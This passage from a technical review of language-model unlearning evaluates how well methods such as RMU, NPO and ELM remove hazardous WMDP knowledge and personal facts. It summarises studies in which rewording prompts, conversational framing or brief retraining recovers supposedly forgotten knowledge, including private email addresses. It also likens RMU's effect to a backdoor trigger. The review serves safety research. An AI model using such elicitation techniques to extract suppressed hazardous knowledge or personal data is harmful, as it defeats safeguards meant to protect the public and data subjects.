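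The table shows Llama-3 8B's accuracy in percent. The last column covers its first answers to MMLU, a general-knowledge test that the model should still do well on.

| Model | First answer | After correction | After reconsidering | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 66.9 | 83.1 | 65.5 | 57.4 |
| Gradient ascent | 25.0 | 75.7 | 41.5 | 24.8 |
| NPO | 24.9 | 70.2 | 47.8 | 27.7 |
| RMU | 26.9 | 53.8 | 26.8 | 55.2 |

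Correction gives the model information. A model that guesses has a 25% chance of being right at first, and a one-in-three chance on each question it missed once its first choice is gone. Its expected final accuracy is

$$0.25+0.75\times\frac{1}{3}=0.50.$$

After gradient ascent, accuracy was 75.7%, well above the 50% expected from guessing. On the questions it had missed, the model was right 67.5% of the time, which corresponds to knowing about a third of the answers and guessing the rest. When the model was asked to reconsider, without any hint about the answer, its accuracy rose from 25% to 41.5%, and after NPO it almost doubled. The effect was much weaker in the other model, Zephyr 7B, where accuracy after reconsidering was 28.9% for gradient ascent and 25.1% for NPO.

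Pan and Wang conclude that static tests overestimate forgetting. The last column of the table suggests a less specific explanation. After gradient ascent or NPO, Llama did about as well as guessing on general-knowledge questions, so it had lost its ability to handle multiple-choice questions on any subject. A second try may have restored some of that ability along with its biology knowledge. For example, a model that always picks the same letter would get about 25% right on both tests and could do much better once that letter was unavailable.

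Their other experiment supports this interpretation. Before the test question, the model answered other questions in a conversation and received feedback. After multiple-choice questions on sociology, the NPO model's accuracy rose by about the same amount on biology (from 25% to 32%) and general knowledge (from 28% to 36%).

RMU is the better test of selective forgetting because it left general knowledge almost intact. The RMU model's accuracy barely changed on a second attempt. Pan and Wang suspect that this reflects rigidity, since the model often repeated its answer even after being told it was wrong. But rigidity can't explain the result when they removed the first answer from the options and forced a new choice. The model was then right on only 36.8% of the questions it had missed, close to the 33.3% expected from guessing.

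RMU's general-knowledge accuracy fell from 55% to 23% when earlier questions in the conversation were about biology. Mentioning the forgotten field evidently disrupted later answers, even on unrelated subjects.

### Related text in distant wording

Some unlearning requests are meant to remove everything a model learned from a text, not just the answers to particular questions. In *The Erasure Illusion*, Jia, Li and colleagues (2025) examined whether common measures of forgetting can detect what remains after such a request. They fine-tuned Llama-3 8B on 12 fantasy novels and fan fiction based on them, then used NPO to remove one novel published after the model's original training. Fan-fiction sentences tended to look less forgotten the further they were from the novel, as measured by the model's internal vectors.

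The fan fiction could also explain that result, since the model had trained on it and it was not in the forget set. Jia and colleagues avoid this problem in their main experiment by generating new sentences. They fine-tune a copy of the original model on the forget set and look for sentences that become more probable, assuming that these draw on knowledge from the forget set. They repeatedly rephrase the sentences to move them away from the forget set in the model's vector space, and keep 100 that are fluent, sufficiently distant and still more probable in the copy than in the original.

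They did this for the novel, for toxic online comments and for WMDP's biology texts. Using three models and two unlearning methods, NPO and RMU, they produced 18 unlearned models. They then applied seven measures to the generated sentences and to the forget set, including the probability of the text and tests of whether it had been in the training data. They counted a measure as inconsistent if its averages on the two sets of text differed by more than half a standard deviation, which happened in 77 of the 126 cases (61.1%).

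This figure combines 68 cases in which the generated sentences looked less forgotten than the forget set and nine in which they looked more forgotten. Most of the evidence that related text had survived comes from the novel, where 38 of 42 comparisons suggested it, compared with 15 of 42 for each of the other two sets, the toxic comments and the biology texts.

Even for the novel, the generated sentences may contain little that is specific to the book. A model probably assigns higher probability to its own fluent prose than to a novelist's, whether or not it has forgotten anything. A reference model trained without the book might assign similar probabilities to these sentences, but Jia and colleagues did not train one. The study shows that a score on the forget set can be a poor guide to how a model handles related text, but not that someone could recover particular facts about the plot.

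### Rewording the training text

Two studies seem to suggest that wording matters much less. In *LLM Unlearning on Noisy Forget Sets*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite WMDP's biology texts before unlearning. With RMU, unlearning on the original texts lowered accuracy on the usual test questions from 63.9% to 32.3%, and unlearning on the rewritten texts lowered it to 31.4%. The two unlearned models' errors overlapped by more than 93%, whereas two unrelated models that each missed 68% of the questions would share about two thirds of their errors by chance.

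The rewriting changed the sentences but kept 94.5% of the tokens that a language model picked out as most relevant to the hazardous subject. Unlearning with only those tokens worked about as well as unlearning with the full texts. This suggests that sentence structure matters little if the key terms stay the same, but it provides no evidence about replacing a person's name with a nickname throughout the forget set.

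The results also show that ORT's token explanation does not cover every case. The forget set was ordinary text, so training had never suppressed the answer letters used in the multiple-choice test, but accuracy still fell close to guessing. RMU changes the model's internal representations, which may help forgetting carry over to a different answer format.

In *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) varied the wording earlier, when the model first learned the facts. They used TOFU and a set of 862 facts about 100 other invented people. One version of each model learned every fact from a single description, and another learned it from several paraphrases. They then unlearned some of the facts with gradient ascent or task vectors, and compared how much of those facts the model forgot with how much else it lost.

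Facts learned in several phrasings were easier to remove than facts learned in one, even when the test used a wording that had appeared in neither training nor unlearning. Before unlearning, they were also easier to recall in new wordings. Llama2 7B gave the right answer in an unseen wording an average probability of 0.47 after learning from one description and 0.68 after learning from several. A plausible reason is that varied phrasing teaches the model one general association instead of several tied to particular sentences, so unlearning has only one association to weaken.

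Shared wording could explain why this seems to conflict with the finding that facts learned in six languages were harder to unlearn from one of them. English paraphrases usually share the person's name and many other words, while translations may share almost none, so a model could plausibly form one association from the paraphrases and several from the translations.

Both studies are consistent with the failures on ORT, because they changed the text used for learning or unlearning, while ORT changed the questions asked afterwards. By Kim and colleagues' approximation, forgetting spreads to test questions to the extent that their gradient points the same way as the forget set's. Rewriting the forget set may leave its gradient nearly unchanged, so the model would forget the same things. Changing the test from a direct question to multiple choice changes the gradient of the test questions,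 which may then point in a very different direction from the forget set's. A developer could therefore get the same result from ten versions of a forget set and still have a model that reveals the answer in a format none of them covered.

Wu and colleagues also found that a fact was much harder to remove if the model had learned it from a passage that also contained facts to be kept. This is usually the case for a real person. An article about a clockmaker, for example, is likely to mention her mother's job and her best-known clock in the same paragraph.

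## Hazardous technical terms

The alias problem is different for a hazardous field than for a person. A field doesn't have one name attached to a limited set of facts, and its technical terms are part of the knowledge that unlearning has to remove. Researchers have reworded questions about hazardous biology to take out these terms, but their results provide little evidence about synonyms.

### How a field differs from a person

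TOFU's questions use one name for each author. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that WMDP's forget set for biology contains 24,453 documents, and scientific papers often use several names for one thing. As a harmless example, a developer might want a model to forget the pharmacology of aspirin. Medical papers call the drug aspirin, acetylsalicylic acid or ASA, sometimes on the same page, so unlearning from them would act on all three names. A forget set for a scientific field may therefore cover synonyms that one for a person leaves out. It would still miss names that scientists seldom write, such as slang or old trade names.

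Descriptions also work differently for technical terms than for people. Replacing a person's name with "the clockmaker who rebuilt the tide clock at Port Sellick" makes a question harder because the model has to work out who she is. Replacing "anticoagulant" with "a drug that slows blood clotting" explains the term and may make the question easier. Replacing it with "a drug" may not give enough information to identify the term.

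Models already know much of what WMDP tests from their ordinary training, so researchers can unlearn it without teaching it first, as *ICCU* (2026) points out. This is more realistic than TOFU, but nobody controls where the knowledge came from. *SHRED* (2026) searched the forget set for the longer words in each correct answer. At least one appeared for 92.9% of the biology questions but only 46.1% of the cybersecurity questions, and many of the matches were coincidences. *SHRED* concludes that a substantial fraction of the questions depend on knowledge from outside the forget set. A model trained without the forget set would presumably still answer some of them, so a score above the 25% expected from guessing isn't always a failure of unlearning.

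Some of the questions may not be hazardous at all. In *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026), human raters judged that 20 of 128 sampled cybersecurity questions tested knowledge that isn't dangerous. The original model's accuracy was 58%. If it kept that accuracy on the 20 harmless questions and guessed on the rest, it would score

$$\frac{0.25\times108+0.58\times20}{128}\approx0.30.$$

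If the model answered all 20 correctly, it would score 37%, the same as after the paper's own unlearning method. That score could therefore mean that the model lost all of its dangerous knowledge, or that it lost only part of its knowledge, dangerous and harmless alike.

O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest option gives 46% accuracy on the multiple-choice biology questions. They made a stricter test by dropping questions that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868 of 1,273. Shortcuts like these still work after someone rewords the question, because the options stay the same.

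### Early tests without the jargon

Doshi and Stickland (2024) ran an early study of rewording on WMDP in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* They suspected that unlearned models were reacting to technical vocabulary, so in one test they replaced the jargon in each question with common words. In others, they translated the question, changed its style or put answered examples before it. They applied RMU and LLMU, a form of gradient ascent, to Zephyr 7B and Llama-3 8B.

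The largest increase in accuracy they reported, 1,750%, was from 1.0% to 17.8% on cybersecurity, which is still below the accuracy of random guessing. Accuracy can be this low because they counted a response as wrong if it didn't choose an option, and the unlearned models often chose none.

After LLMU, Llama's accuracy on the biology questions rose from 3.0% with the original questions to 37.4% with the most successful new version. The model had chosen an option for only about 5% of the original questions, but when it did, it was right 59.4% of the time. Some of the knowledge had clearly survived, and the new version mainly got the model to answer more often. After RMU, by contrast, Llama's accuracy on the biology questions it answered was below 35% for every new version.

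Doshi and Stickland concluded that unlearning had added a filter without removing the information. They found that further training on unrelated text restored most of the lost accuracy, which is stronger evidence for this conclusion than the rewordings.

### Eight methods and three rewordings

In *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025) repeated the exercise with eight unlearning methods. For their main tables, they avoided the problem of missing answers by taking the most probable of the four option letters as the model's choice, whatever it would have written.

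A language model reworded WMDP's biology questions in several ways. One version removed the technical terms, another replaced some of them with variables such as X and Y, and a third turned the question into a conversation between two people. The table gives accuracy in percent, and guessing would score 25. The last column is accuracy on a short test of general knowledge. The first row is for Llama-3-8B, and the others for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the version trained to follow instructions.

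| Method | Original questions | Terms removed | Variables | Conversation | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELM, Llama-3-8B | 34.5 | 29.9 | 29.4 | 44.4 | 60.0 |
| ELM | 32.5 | 31.5 | 34.0 | 35.2 | 58.1 |
| RMU | 27.3 | 29.9 | 28.8 | 25.1 | 53.3 |
| RMU + LAT | 30.0 | 29.7 | 31.7 | 24.7 | 50.1 |
| RR | 32.4 | 31.0 | 31.8 | 29.7 | 58.5 |
| TAR | 27.1 | 25.6 | 26.3 | 27.2 | 49.6 |
| PB&J | 32.3 | 33.1 | 32.3 | 32.5 | 61.2 |
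| Gradient difference | 27.4 | 28.1 | 28.8 | 24.7 | 45.6 |
| RepNoise | 25.3 | 25.2 | 25.1 | 24.5 | 37.2 |

ELM (Erasure of Language Memory) trains a model to imitate what the original model would write if its prompt said it was a novice in the field. RR, RMU + LAT and TAR disturb the model's internal vectors, as RMU does. RMU + LAT and TAR also add training meant to make the forgetting harder to undo.

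Removing the terms or replacing them with variables didn't restore accuracy in any row. In Llama-3-8B after ELM, both changes lowered accuracy by about five points. The conversational version raised accuracy by ten points, to 44.4%. After correcting for guesses, accuracy was about 26%, compared with 13% for the original wording.

A ten-point rise on more than a thousand questions is too large to be chance. But when Jang and colleagues tested ELM in four other models, the conversational version changed accuracy by −0.4 to +2.7 points. The large gain may be specific to one model, so it is weak evidence that conversation generally gets around ELM.

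Scores for the other seven methods changed little, and none rose by more than three points on any of these versions. For some methods, this stability may reflect general damage to the model. RepNoise left the model close to guessing on the biology questions however they were worded, but that model also had the lowest general knowledge score in the table. RR and PB&J are better evidence of stable forgetting because they preserved more of the model's other abilities.

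An irrelevant change to the prompt restored much of the accuracy that ELM had removed, so ELM had suppressed knowledge that the model still held. The questions without technical terms had failed to elicit this knowledge, and a low score on them therefore doesn't show that it is gone.

### Were the stripped questions still answerable?

Removing terms from a question can also remove information that any model would need to answer it. Jang and colleagues don't report the original model's score on the same reworded questions, which would be the obvious control. If the original Llama-3-8B would have fallen from well above 60% to 35% without the terms, a score of 29.9% after ELM is almost no evidence of forgetting.

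Doshi and Stickland's results weakly suggest that many such questions remain answerable. After unlearning with LLMU, Zephyr chose an option for about 36% of the biology questions in one version without technical terms and got 60.5% of those right. With the original wording, it answered fewer questions and got 68.9% of those right. These results don't replace the missing control, because the model may have answered mainly the easier questions and the two studies generated their rewordings separately.

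The version with variables has a different weakness because it keeps the technical term in the prompt. The rewriting model was instructed to define each variable before asking the question, so the aspirin example might become "X is acetylsalicylic acid. How does X affect blood clotting?" A model that had learned to react to the term could react as before.

The answer options probably kept their technical terms too, since the instructions covered only the question. For Zephyr after RMU, the share of responses that consisted of an option letter fell from 36.9% to 30.8% when technical terms were removed from the question. It should have risen if those terms were causing the disruption. The terms in the options may have been enough to disrupt its answers, or RMU's effect may depend on the subject as a whole.

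None of these versions replaces a technical name with a synonym. A proper synonym test would do so in both the question and the options, then compare how the original and unlearned models perform. It would also record which names appeared in the forget set. With aspirin as the harmless example, a tester could compare "acetylsalicylic acid" with a trade name that does not appear in the medical papers.

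### When the answer is in the model's own words

Fan and colleagues studied twelve unlearning methods and warned against relying on multiple choice. They also asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct for written answers before and after unlearning, and another model judged whether each answer implied the reference answer. The table shows results for four of the methods, in percent.

| Model | Written answers that imply the right answer | 95% interval |
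|---|---|---|
| Original | 70 | 68–73 |
| NPO | 2 | 1–3 |
| RMU | 16 | 14–18 |
| DPO | 24 | 22–27 |
| ELM | 38 | 35–40 |

The model's multiple-choice accuracy was almost the same after NPO (28%) and RMU (27%), but when it had to write its answers, it was right about eight times as often after RMU as after NPO. After ELM, more than half of the original model's success remained.

NPO's low figure partly reflects damage to the model. In the published example, the model's written answer after NPO is a repeated fragment of text, and its general-knowledge accuracy was 46%, compared with 60% after RMU. Fan and colleagues also found that NPO lowered the scores of all four option letters to similar levels, while RMU mostly changed their order.

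The written test may not be fully open, either. In the same example, the original model's answer begins with an option letter, which suggests that the prompt included the options. If so, some of the 16% after RMU could come from copying an option that happened to be right. Two other judging models gave RMU 17% and 12%, so the ranking of the methods doesn't depend on one judge, but changing the judge wouldn't correct for copying.

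### Harmless questions with a forgotten term

Unlearning can also cause the opposite error, in which a forgotten term makes the model answer a harmless question incorrectly. Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Position: LLM Unlearning Benchmarks are Weak Measures of Progress* by replacing one wrong option in each of a set of general-knowledge questions with a term that is frequent in WMDP's forget set. In the aspirin example, this would be like offering "acetylsalicylic acid" as an answer to an algebra question. The correct answer doesn't change, and the new option is easy to rule out.

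The original Zephyr 7B generally did slightly better on the altered questions. After RMU, accuracy fell by 28% across all subjects, to near the level of guessing. A version of RMU with extra training against attacks did even worse, scoring below guessing in every category tested.

Two later studies found a smaller drop for RMU, but their results for other methods conflict. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* used the same term and also tested a repair. The table gives Zephyr 7B's accuracy, in percent, on general-knowledge questions. NPO, SimNPO and DPO included a penalty for changing the model's predictions on the retain set.

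| Model | Ordinary questions | With a forgotten term | With the term, after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.4 | 59.8 | – |
| RMU | 56.8 | 47.3 | 52.3 |
| NPO | 55.8 | 29.4 | 48.0 |
| SimNPO | 55.9 | 33.3 | 41.9 |
| DPO | 53.7 | 40.8 | 47.1 |

All four unlearned models look almost undamaged on ordinary questions, but when the answer options included one irrelevant term, NPO's accuracy fell by 26 points and RMU's by about 10.

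*BLUR* (Hu, Kale and colleagues, 2025) drew the inserted terms from a list instead of using a single one. RMU's accuracy fell from 61.0% to 49.7%, close to the drop in the table. But accuracy changed little after gradient ascent or after NPO, with or without the penalty. Hu and colleagues suggest that these methods make the forgotten terms so improbable that the model is even less likely to choose them. That can't explain why NPO did so badly in the other study, though differences in training or in the choice of term may. The finding for RMU is more secure than the one for NPO because the two studies agree on it.

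*BLUR* also put a harmless question and a hazardous one into the same prompt. After gradient ascent on WMDP, the overlap between the model's answer to the harmless question and the original model's answer fell from 0.23 to 0.06. Some of that fall may come from asking two questions at once, but it is hard to say how much because Hu and colleagues don't give the original model's overlap on the paired questions.

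### Why RMU reacts to words, and a proposed repair

RMU moves the internal vectors of forget-set text towards a random target $c\mathbf{u}$. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* compares the result to a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes a model's behaviour whenever it appears in the input. During unlearning, the model learns to produce disturbed vectors in response to words from the forget set, and it also does this when one of those words appears in a harmless question.

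The paper models this disturbance as random noise with variance $\eta$ added to the question's representation. A larger $c$ should then make answers less reliable, and in the paper's experiments, accuracy on the altered questions tended to fall as $c$ increased.

The proposed repair, random noise augmentation, adds a little noise to the retain set's vectors during unlearning. For RMU, the retain term becomes

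$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{R}\,\lVert h_\theta(x)-(h_0(x)+\delta)\rVert^2,\qquad \delta\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\nu I),$$

where $\nu$ sets the amount of noise. The model practises keeping its answers stable while its vectors vary slightly, so a stray forgotten term should do less harm.

The paper also estimates the probability that the repaired model resists the effect of the term, meaning that the term no longer makes its prediction worse:

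$$P\approx\frac12-\frac1\pi\arctan\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{\eta}{\nu}}\;\frac{1}{1+r}\right).$$

Here $r$ compares how sensitive the model's loss is to small changes with and without the term. If $\eta=\nu$ and $r=1$, the probability is about 0.35. More noise raises it, but never above 0.5, so in theory the repair is only partial. In practice, too much noise lowered accuracy again.

For RMU, the repair recovered 5 of the 12.5 points that separated the unlearned model from the original on altered questions. It helped NPO more, and accuracy on WMDP stayed nearly the same. The repair protects performance on harmless questions, but the repaired models relearned the hazardous material faster.

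RMU can damage neighbouring subjects even without a stray term. Thaker and colleagues repeat figures from the original WMDP study, in which accuracy fell slightly on general knowledge (from 58.1% to 57.1%) but much more on virology (from 52.4% to 25.9%) and computer security (from 65% to 45%). Whether these losses count as collateral forgetting depends on how much of those subjects the developer wanted to keep.

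If a forgotten term can disrupt an algebra question, part of RMU's unlearning must depend on the term itself. Wang and colleagues' finding that unlearning worked about as well with only the key terms of the biology texts also suggests this. A synonym that never appeared in the forget set might therefore cause less disruption and leave more of the knowledge accessible. But RMU's scores stayed low when Jang and colleagues removed terms from the questions, so the prediction about synonyms still needs to be tested.

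### Filtering documents before training

A developer can avoid the need for unlearning by leaving hazardous documents out of the training data. If the model never learns the facts, a user can't retrieve them with a synonym. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without filtering.

Their filter had two stages. The first checked each training document against a list of key terms that a language model had extracted from WMDP's biology forget set. Documents with at least two of these terms went on to a classifier, a smaller model they had trained to tell hazardous biology from ordinary biology and other text. The rest went straight into the training data. Because the first stage cleared more than 90% of documents, the classifier needed less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

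They also tried the list alone, which removed 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.36% in a final stage with more specialised text. Adding the classifier in the final stage reduced the share removed to 4.96%. The classifier therefore approved almost half of the documents that the list alone would have removed, which suggests that technical terms often appear in harmless text.

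Filtering had no visible effect on unrelated knowledge. The filtered models did about as well as guessing when O'Brien and colleagues scored each answer separately, without showing the model the options. On multiple-choice questions, they scored lower than the unfiltered model but slightly higher than models treated with circuit breaking, a method that, like RMU, scrambles internal vectors. The filtered models also resisted relearning the material far better than models treated after training.

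These models could also help researchers test unlearning. WMDP has no reference model, but a filtered model is a rough substitute because it has the same design as the unfiltered one and has seen much less of the hazardous material. A tester could apply unlearning to a copy of the unfiltered model, then prompt the unfiltered, unlearned and filtered models with the same synonyms to estimate how much hazardous knowledge is still accessible after unlearning. The estimate would be approximate because the filter removed more than the forget set and may have missed some relevant documents.

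With filtering, the synonym problem arises in the training data rather than in the user's question. A document that uses one listed term and several unlisted synonyms falls short of the two matches needed to reach the classifier. The classifier assesses the whole text and might have recognised the subject, but it receives only the documents that the term list flags. Record linkage has the same weakness, because later steps can't recover a match that blocking has discarded. If any facts pass the filter this way, the model would learn them under the unlisted name.

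Term lists can look more effective than they are if the test uses the same terms. Thaker and colleagues showed this on TOFU with a simple output filter that withheld an answer if the forgotten author's exact full name appeared in the question or the response. The filter caught 399 of the 400 cases and missed one that used only the author's surname. TOFU almost always gives the full name, so the result is weak evidence of how the filter would handle questions that use a nickname.

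A milder version of this problem may affect the filtering experiment, because O'Brien and colleagues took both their term list and their test from WMDP. The low scores show that few of the tested facts got through the filter, but they are weaker evidence that it caught documents in other languages or older texts with different vocabulary.

Developers can miss fewer documents by adding synonyms from registries, requiring only one match, or running the classifier on every document. The first two options send more harmless documents to the classifier, and the third uses more computing power. O'Brien and colleagues chose to remove too much rather than too little, which makes sense for hazardous knowledge but means the model also loses some ordinary science.

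Filtering has other limits. A filtered model can still use hazardous information if a search tool or a user supplies it in the prompt. Filtering also can't help someone who asks for deletion after training, unless the developer retrains the model. Outsiders have little basis for judging companies' filters. O'Brien and colleagues noted in 2025 that several leading developers had mentioned filtering their training data, but none had given precise details of what they removed, how they found it or how they checked the result.

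## Relearning and leakage after unlearning

An unlearned model that fails every question it is asked about a person may still hold the facts, because an untried name or wording might reach them. In relearning experiments, researchers train the unlearned model a little further and check whether forgotten facts come back, rather than trying more questions on the unchanged model.

### Telling hidden facts from deleted ones

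Suppose one model has unlearned Teodora Vashkirin, and a reference model was never trained on facts about her. Both fail when asked what her mother did for a living. A tester then trains both on the same facts about other clockmakers. If only the unlearned model now answers that her mother piloted a ferry, the answer can't have come from the new training, so unlearning had only suppressed it.

Some earlier experiments trained the model on the forgotten material and counted the steps until its accuracy recovered. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, point out that the number of steps alone can't be used to distinguish a hidden fact from a deleted one. The model can learn even a deleted fact from this training, so the count means little without a comparison. Some unlearning methods also aim to slow later training, which could make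 a hidden fact look deleted.

They define removal precisely. Let $Y$ be the answer to a question, $\theta$ the original model's weights and $U$ the unlearning procedure. The information is gone if and only if

$$I(U(\theta);Y)=0,$$

where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. For example, the World Health Organization dates from 1948. If it had dated from 1949, the original model's weights would have been slightly different. After complete removal, nobody could work out from the weights which of the two years the model had learned. This is impractical to calculate for a large model, so experiments estimate it by trying to bring the fact back.

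### Titles and surnames in 2024

In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) retrained unlearned models on text related to the forgotten material but without the answers to the test questions. In one experiment, they trained the small model Phi-1.5 on TOFU's facts about fictitious authors, then used gradient ascent to make it unlearn ten of those authors. They retrained it on text that mentioned only one book by each author and tested whether it could name the others. For Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, the original model named *Le Petit Sultan*, the unlearned model wrote "Tensor Law", and the retrained model named *Le Petit Sultan* again.

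The unlearned model recovered titles of the missing books in 20% to 40% of cases, while a control copy of Phi-1.5 trained only on the retraining text never named any of them. This is convincing evidence that the titles didn't come from the retraining text alone. Models that had been unlearned only briefly recovered titles in more than 70% of cases. Longer retraining didn't always improve recovery. After 48 steps, the model produced "Promise by the River Algiers", apparently copying from *Promise by the Seine*, a title in its retraining text.

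The other main experiment used the Harry Potter books and the model Llama-2 7B. The retraining text came from one of the books, with every sentence containing "Hermione" or "Granger" removed. When the question was which character defends the house-elves, the unlearned model's answer was "Emily" before retraining and "Hermione Granger" afterwards.

In the variant of this experiment that comes closest to testing aliases, Hu and colleagues deleted only the first names "Hermione" and "Ron" from the retraining text and left the surnames "Granger" and "Weasley". Before retraining, the unlearned model continued a passage about Harry's friends with invented characters named Sarah and Tomas. After retraining, it named Hermione Granger and Ron Weasley. The researchers attribute this to first names and surnames usually appearing together, so that training on one can bring back the other.

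This is a single example, reported without a success rate. The surnames may not have been necessary, since the main version of the experiment recovered Hermione's full name from text that contained neither her first name nor her surname. A surname is also already part of the canonical name, so the result provides little evidence about a nickname like "Wren".

A simpler experiment shows that the strength of an association affects relearning. Hu and colleagues taught Llama-2 7B sequences of common first names in which the pair "Anthony Mark" appeared a set number of times, then made it unlearn the sequences until it never produced the pair. They retrained it on sequences that stopped at "Anthony" and never included "Mark". The table shows how often the pair came back, in percent.

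| Length of retraining | Pair had appeared once | 3 times | 5 times | 7 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 steps | 0 | 1 | 2 | 8 |
| 12 steps | 0 | 1 | 17 | 48 |
| 17 steps | 0 | 23 | 97 | 100 |

If the same holds for real names, a nickname that appears beside the full name in many documents should be easier to recover than one that appeared beside it once. But this experiment tested only recall of another name and included no facts about people.

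Retraining also reversed much of the unlearning on WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge. In one case, gradient ascent had reduced a model's average score for written answers to 1.27 out of 10. Retraining on general-knowledge passages that contained no direct answers raised it to 6.2, close to the original level. Another language model rated the answers for quality, and the unlearned model's published answer was garbled, so part of the gain may be recovered fluency.

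### Training on some facts to test others

Deeb and Roger's experiments, also from 2024, used multiple-choice questions, which makes fluency less of a concern. They made Llama 3 8B unlearn a set of facts, retrained it on 628 of them and tested it on the other 157. They chose facts that give little help in guessing one another, such as the years of unrelated events in the twentieth century. Their measure of success was

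$$\text{recovery rate}=\frac{\text{accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{accuracy of the original model after the same retraining}}.$$

For facts the model had learned in its original training, the recovery rate was at least 88% with all three unlearning methods: gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers. These figures cover models that had lost no more than 5% of their accuracy on material they were meant to keep. The rate doesn't correct for guessing, but most of the knowledge had survived even with that correction. If the original model scored 70%, for example, a recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of 61.6%, or about 81% of the original model's advantage over guessing.

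Damaging the model more severely didn't remove the facts either. In one test, RMU was strong enough to reduce accuracy to 25% on material the model was supposed to keep, but retraining still largely restored the years it was supposed to forget.

The results differed for randomly generated birthdays, which the researchers had taught the model through fine-tuning. RMU again had a high recovery rate, but the rates for gradient difference and training on wrong answers stayed below 35%. A model that had never seen the birthdays scored at most 31.2% after the same retraining, so a recovery rate below 35% is about what complete removal would produce if the original model knew nearly all of them.

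TOFU's facts also enter the model through fine-tuning, so unlearning methods may remove them more thoroughly than facts about a real person that the model learned in its original training. However, Deeb and Roger tested only one dataset of fine-tuned facts, and Hu and colleagues recovered some of TOFU's book titles.

Another experiment by the same researchers tested whether retraining can recover facts about particular people that a model has been trained to withhold. They taught the model birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then trained only the second half to withhold some people's birthdays and give others'. Accuracy on the withheld birthdays fell from 98% to 35%. Retraining on some of them brought accuracy on the other withheld birthdays back to 83%. So training on facts about some people can restore facts about others, at least in a model built to hide them this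 way.

A low recovery rate still doesn't guarantee removal. If a method hid each fact in a different part of the network, retraining on some of the facts might leave the others hidden. The test also needs facts that can't be inferred from one another, and these are hard to find for a single person because, for example, a birthplace often suggests a nationality.

### Private email addresses

In *Sleeping Secrets*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether personal details can return without training on any genuine records. They trained six models, with about 0.1 to 4 billion parameters, on names and email addresses from the Enron corpus of real company emails. They then trained the models on other text, which made them recall fewer addresses. Brief fine-tuning on candidate addresses that the models had generated themselves raised recall of 100 target addresses by 6 to 21 percentage points.

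Recall rose most in GPT-2 Medium, from 42% to 63%. A matched copy that had never been trained on the target addresses scored 13% both before and after the same fine-tuning, so the gain in the other copy depended on what it had already learned. The matched copy could get some addresses right because work addresses often follow from a person's name. Recall still rose to 57.3% when the fine-tuning used only people who were in neither the original training nor the test.

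A bound from the paper helps explain how other people's addresses can have this effect. Let $g_S$ be the average gradient on the fine-tuning examples and $g_T$ the average gradient on the target addresses. A training step with learning rate $\eta$ changes the loss on the targets by at most

$$-\eta\,\langle g_T,g_S\rangle+\frac{\beta\eta^2}{2}\lVert g_S\rVert^2,$$

where $\beta$ limits how quickly the gradient can change. The first term is Kim and colleagues' approximation for gradient ascent with the sign reversed. If the two gradients point in sufficiently similar directions, the targets become more probable even though the examples contain none of the targets' names or addresses. This alone doesn't guarantee that the model will write the right address.

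The models in the main experiment had lost access to the addresses through ordinary training on other text, so the main result doesn't show that unlearning fails. When Li and colleagues used NPO to unlearn the addresses, the same fine-tuning recovered almost nothing: recall went from 71.0% to 71.3% with a moderate setting and stayed at 32.0% with a stronger one. These figures don't prove that the addresses were removed, because many were still available without retraining, and fine-tuning on genuine records generally recovered more in the main experiment. Recovery also weakened sharply when the pairings were random, so much of the effect may depend on the regular form of email addresses.

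### Which methods resist relearning

Whether facts come back also depends on the unlearning method. Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026) compared their method, RepSelect, with gradient difference, NPO, SimNPO, RMU and UNDIAL, which trains a model towards adjusted versions of its own outputs. They used three models and five datasets, one of which covers ten famous people from RWKU. After relearning, RepSelect's reduction in the probability of the forgotten answers was 4 to 40 times as large as the best competitor's in every combination of model and dataset.

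The table gives the average probability of the right answer, in percent, for Llama 3.1 8B on WMDP's biology questions. The retraining used facts from other questions.

| Model | Before retraining | Highest after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 16.0 | 16.8 |
| NPO | 13.7 | 14.8 |
| RepSelect | 2.0 | 3.8 |

A version of NPO designed to resist relearning ended at 15.6%, slightly worse than ordinary NPO.

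NPO did poorly here mainly because the model had forgotten little before retraining, rather than because of relearning. Sondej and colleagues stopped every method once it had changed the model's predictions on ordinary text by a small fixed amount, and NPO achieved little within that limit. At the loosest limit they tried, RepSelect's figure after retraining fell to 0.5% and no other method got below 11%, but RepSelect had also reduced the model's score on a general-knowledge test from 71% to 49%.

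The results for abusive answers about animals are clearer evidence of reversal. On Llama, several older methods matched RepSelect before retraining, but retraining completely undid their effect. RepSelect's reduction on this dataset was only about 13%, so a method can do many times better than the others and still produce only modest forgetting.

For the famous people, the retraining text was half of the forget-set passages. Some of those passages may state the tested facts, so a model that recovers an answer could have newly learned it from them. The comparison between methods is still fair because they all had the same retraining text, but the results can't show how much each model had kept after unlearning.

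Sondej and colleagues attribute the weakness of older methods to where they change the model. They find the directions in which the forget set's gradients vary most. These directions mostly represent common words and general subject matter, which the forget set shares with harmless text. In one layer of Llama, 34% of the change made by retraining (within the directions they analysed) fell in the top 50 directions. The older methods made 33% to 41% of their changes in those directions, compared with about 6% for RepSelect.

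RepSelect weakens those directions before it updates the model. For a vector $a$, the top $k$ directions $v_i$ and their strengths $\lambda_i$, it calculates

$$a'=a-\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left(1-\frac{\lambda_{\min}}{\lambda_i}\right)\langle a,v_i\rangle v_i,$$

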